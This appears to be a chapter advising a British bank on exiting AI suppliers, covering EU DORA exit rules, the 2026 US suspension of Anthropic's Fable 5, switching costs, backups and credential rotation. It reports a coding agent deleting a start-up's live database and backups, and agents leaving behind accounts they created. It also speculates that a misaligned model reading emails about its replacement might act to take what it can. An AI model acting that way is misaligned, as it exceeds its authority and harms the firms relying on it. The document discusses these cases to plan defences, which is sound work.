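The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, has detailed rules on leaving a technology supplier. A bank that operates only in Britain falls outside the Act but could still use it as a checklist. Under Article 28, a firm must be able to end a contract in any of four circumstances:

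1. The supplier significantly breaches the law or the contract.
2. The firm's monitoring reveals something that could change how the service performs, such as a material change in the supplier's situation.
3. The supplier shows weaknesses in how it manages technology risk, particularly in how it protects data.
4. The arrangement prevents the regulator from supervising the firm effectively.

If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs an exit strategy. It must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, falling short of its regulatory duties or harming the service to its clients. It must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move its data to another supplier or back in-house. The strategy must allow for a decline in the quality of the service, so the duty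 covers a model that keeps running but produces worse output, though the firm still has to detect the decline.

Before signing such a contract, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace (Article 29). The contract must include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves elsewhere (Article 30). The Act does not fix the length of this period.

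A transition period helps in an ordinary commercial dispute, but it helps much less if the supplier goes bankrupt or a government forbids it to continue. A bank that suspects its model is helping a criminal gang will not want to keep using it for several more months.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's customers had no transition period in June 2026. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff.

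The order arrived at 5.21pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Willison (2026) published the results of a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. The calls worked normally until shortly before 10pm, more than four and a half hours after the order. They then began to fail with an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic did not redirect the calls itself, so a program that asked for Fable 5 by name would have stopped working unless it had its own automatic fallback.

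Customers thus had an obvious substitute, but some had work to do before they could use it. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to look for every system that could call the suspended models, directly or indirectly, and to check whether their validation procedures, data-handling restrictions or promises to customers required a review before they switched. The firm thought the suspension especially important for companies whose software automatically adopts a supplier's newest model. Such a company might have come to depend on Fable 5 within three days without anyone deciding that it should.

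The government had imposed the restrictions after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic added a new filter, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to the big cloud platforms soon afterwards.

Fable 5 behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than before and sends them to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. A bank that had used Fable 5 would have been wise to treat the returning version as a new model and test it on the bank's 200 known payments before relying on it again.

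### Why June was a mild test

The suspended models were only three days old, so it is unlikely that many firms had built an important process around them. Those that had could go back to what they had used the week before. Anthropic's other models also stayed available, so customers did not need a new supplier. Infosecurity Magazine writes that thousands of organisations lost access, but many of them may have had very little disruption.

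A model that a firm has used for two years would be harder to lose. Suppose the bank lost its only model for the same 19 days and had no working set of fixed rules. Its analysts could still check the high-value alerts, but 17,000 others a day, or 323,000 in total, would go unchecked. The team normally has time for 2,000 extra alerts a day, so clearing that backlog by hand would take more than five months. If the model came back and sorted the backlog, it would pass on about 16,000 alerts, which the analysts could handle in about eight days, but much of the suspicious money would be gone by then.

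An order that covered several suppliers would be worse. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That request applied to a launch, so customers did not lose anything they already used. But it suggests that one government could restrict two rival suppliers at about the same time, and a bank whose main model and standby both come from American companies could then lose both. The suppliers' other customers would be looking for alternatives at the same time.

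On 18 August the UK government commissioned an urgent review of the economic and national security risks of losing access to advanced American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A British bank could reduce its exposure by keeping an openly available model on its own machines. Such a model might be less capable, and the bank would have to pay for the hardware, but no supplier could switch it off remotely.

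A firm can also lose a supplier over a dispute between that supplier and someone else. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a version of its model without safeguards against use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the Defense Department and its partners could then no longer use Anthropic's products. A contractor on good terms with Anthropic would still have needed an exit plan.

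### How hard it is to change supplier

Executives may be too optimistic about changing AI suppliers. Zapier surveyed 542 American executives and found that 89% believed they could switch within a month. Yet 58% of those who had tried said the attempt had failed or taken far more effort than expected, according to *Resilience by Design* (2026), a brief by the management consultancy Bain that cites the survey. The brief also reports that 74% of the executives said losing their main AI supplier would disrupt their operations.

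Zapier sells software for connecting AI tools, so it benefits when companies worry about depending on one supplier. Its 58% figure also combines moves that failed with moves that were only harder than expected. The survey is therefore better evidence that companies underestimate the work than of how often the moves fail.

Much of the bank's work would be finding out whether the new model is as good as the old one. It could run both on the same alerts for a month and have analysts decide every alert on which the models disagree. If they disagreed on 2% of alerts, or 400 a day, this would take eight analysts. The comparison would show where only one model was wrong but would not reveal mistakes that both made. The old model must also still be running, which it would be during a transition period but not after a sudden suspension. A bank that wants the option of leaving quickly therefore has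 to compare the models beforehand, and repeat the comparison whenever either supplier makes a significant change.

The bank should also be careful about training the new model on its archive of past alerts and outcomes. The old model made 95% of the decisions in it without review, and about five a day were wrong, so a replacement trained on them might learn to clear the same kinds of suspicious payment. The bank would do better to use decisions that analysts made or later events confirmed, though it will have far fewer of these.

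### What leaving does not undo

Ending a bank's contract for a model does not undo the work the model has already done. An agent may have written code that the bank still runs, changed records or settings, or copied passwords. In the worst case, it may have deleted the data the bank needs in order to recover.

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted the company's entire live database with one command, and the cloud provider, Railway, allowed the same command to delete the backups. PocketOS was out of action for 30 hours and appeared to have lost months of customer data. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production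 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task.

Tom's Hardware reports that Railway at first seemed unable to recover any of PocketOS's data, but had restored it by 27 April, apparently in full. Railway also extended a policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out a deletion. Cancelling the coding tool after the deletion would not have helped PocketOS, because it needed a copy of its data that the agent had not destroyed.

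A supporter of the supplier argument could fairly call this an ordinary accident. An employee with the same access could have made the same mistake, and Maersk nearly lost every copy of its most important network data years before organisations began embedding language models. The usual remedy of keeping a backup elsewhere would have worked here too.

### Backups, clean copies and credentials

The bank should keep some backups where no agent has permission to change or delete them. They need a separate account with separate credentials, and ideally storage that prevents anyone from deleting a copy before a fixed date. This protects against both accidental and deliberate deletion. A 48-hour delay is also useful, but only if somebody notices the deletion in that time. PocketOS noticed because its service stopped. If an agent instead changed one account number in every thousand, the bank might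 not notice for months, and each new backup would include the wrong numbers.

Backups therefore have to go back further than the time it takes to discover a problem. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done. A bank that discovered a problem after 54 days but kept its daily backups for only 30 would have no copy from before the problem began. Keeping one copy a month for two years would add only 24 copies.

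The safest backup to restore is one made before the model had any access. If a bank gave the model access two years ago, that backup is two years old, and the bank could not realistically reset its customers' balances to what they were then.

The organisation could instead restore different kinds of data in different ways. It could return its software and settings to the old version, then reapply the later changes that people have checked. For payments, it could keep a separate log where the payment system records every transaction and the model cannot delete anything. It could then calculate current balances from the old copy and the log.

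The bank would also have to replace passwords and access keys. It should cut off the model first, because otherwise the model might read the new ones too. Then it should cancel every credential the model could have seen, including those the model was never meant to use. It should also look for accounts the model created, like those an agent left behind in the AI Security Institute's tests. Replacing credentials can cause an outage if a forgotten program still relies on an old key, so the bank should rehearse this too.

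An organisation can stop using a model more easily if the model never had much access. The bank's monitoring model can clear alerts but cannot edit records or create payments, so the bank could stop using it without restoring any data. But if the bank learned that a gang had influenced the model for a month, it would have to recheck 570,000 clearances. A second model could sort them, but this would not recover money that had already left.

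### Stopping in minutes, leaving in months

| Event | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes PocketOS's database and backups | 9 seconds |
| Anthropic cuts off Fable 5 after the government's order | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| PocketOS's service is down | 30 hours |
| Railway waits before carrying out a deletion | 48 hours |
| Fable 5 is unavailable | 19 days |
| A company changes AI supplier, as most executives in Zapier's survey expected | Up to a month |
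| A supplier continues its service during a transition period under EU law | No fixed length |

An exit plan takes weeks or months to carry out, so it cannot prevent harm that takes seconds or minutes. Over an eight-hour day, the bank's model clears about 40 alerts a minute, so if stopping it took ten minutes longer, it would clear another 400. The bank therefore needs a separate procedure for stopping the model at once, though the contract can end months later. Somebody on duty must have the authority and the means to cut off the model's access without the supplier's help.

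If a bank suspects that a gang is steering its model, or that the model is misaligned, it should cut off the model's access before it gives the supplier notice, and rely on its fixed rules and analysts until the replacement is ready. Banks often take a similar precaution with traders, who may lose access to the trading systems the day they resign but stay on the payroll until their notice period ends. The precaution makes even more sense when a gang may be steering the model, because a gang that learns its access is about to end has a reason to take what it can immediately. A misaligned model might do the same if it could read the bank's emails about replacing it, though that is more speculative.
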